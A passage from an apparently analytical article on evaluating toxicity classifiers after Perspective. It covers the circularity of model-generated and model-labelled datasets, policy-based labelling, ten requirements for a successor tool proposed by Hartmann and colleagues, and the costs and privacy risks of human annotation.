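Developers can now use one language model to write a toxicity dataset, label it and grade other systems on it, which brings back several of the problems that Perspective caused. The dataset will contain only the kinds of abuse that the model produces, much as selecting texts by Perspective score favoured the abuse that Perspective recognised. If developers take the labels from the prompts, the labels describe the text they requested, which may differ from the text the model wrote, as it often did in ToxiGen.

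If the same model both labels and grades the texts, its errors go unnoticed, as Perspective's did. A grader from another company may not help much, because it may have been trained on largely the same text.

A written policy solves part of this problem. Perspective's users read one definition of toxicity while its raters followed another, but people and models can both apply the same written policy. Readers can also check whether a surprising label follows from the policy or is a mistake. Researchers studying hate speech can write a policy that defines it, instead of relying on a toxicity score.

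A model can still misapply the policy. Two models given the same rule against "demeaning stereotypes" can both miss the same stereotype. Researchers can also overfit the policy to their human labels by rewording it until the model's verdicts match. They then need fresh labels to measure the error rate, as they would after tuning a threshold.

The circularity ends only when people apply the policy to a random sample of the texts without seeing the model's labels. If a model generated all the texts, even this sample cannot reveal kinds of abuse that the dataset lacks. Researchers need texts from real users to find those.

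### What a successor would need

Hartmann and colleagues propose ten requirements for a tool that could replace Perspective in research:

| Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | A citable version of the model, data and metric behind every result |
| Validity | A stated concept, and the conditions under which the tool measures it |
| Context | Information about the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation |
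| Uncertainty | A score that reflects how far people agree |
| Languages | Separate validation and results for each language |
| Independence | Open-source code, no reliance on one vendor, and separation from the systems under test |
| Transparency | Model weights, training data and annotation rules that outsiders can audit |
| Legitimacy | A definition developed with affected communities that preserves their disagreements |
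| Accountability | Continuous independent audits, with published findings and fixes |
| Sustainability | Funding that does not depend on any single institution |

They find that no available classifier meets the requirements for both reproducibility and validity. A single study can come close if its researchers download a guard model, publish the exact version, policy and settings, and measure the model's errors on a random human-labelled sample. But each team would still have its own definition, without the shared reference point that made Perspective so convenient.

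Hartmann and colleagues want research associations to set up a permanent working group for shared tools. As a precedent, they cite Dynabench, a testing platform that began inside Meta and moved to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022 instead of closing.

One objection to the proposal is its cost, which it does not estimate. The human labels for one study need not be expensive. HateCheck's annotators earned £16 an hour. At that rate, and assuming 20 seconds per rating, five ratings for each of 1,000 comments would cost about £440. Recording disagreement properly would cost more. With 100 ratings per comment, the total rises to about £8,900, or £160,000 for the 18 languages that Perspective supported, before training, management and computing. Somebody would also have to pay for new labels as language changes, and Hartmann and colleagues note that research grants rarely last as long as infrastructure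 needs maintenance.

Privacy problems are harder to solve with money. To recognise a reclaimed slur, a tool may need data on the writer's sexual orientation, and a database of such information could endanger the people it is meant to protect. Publishing details of annotators' identities and beliefs creates a similar risk for them. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge this conflict without resolving it. One of their rules would limit the damage by requiring a tool to report when it has no information about the speaker or the conversation, and not to score the comment as though context were irrelevant.
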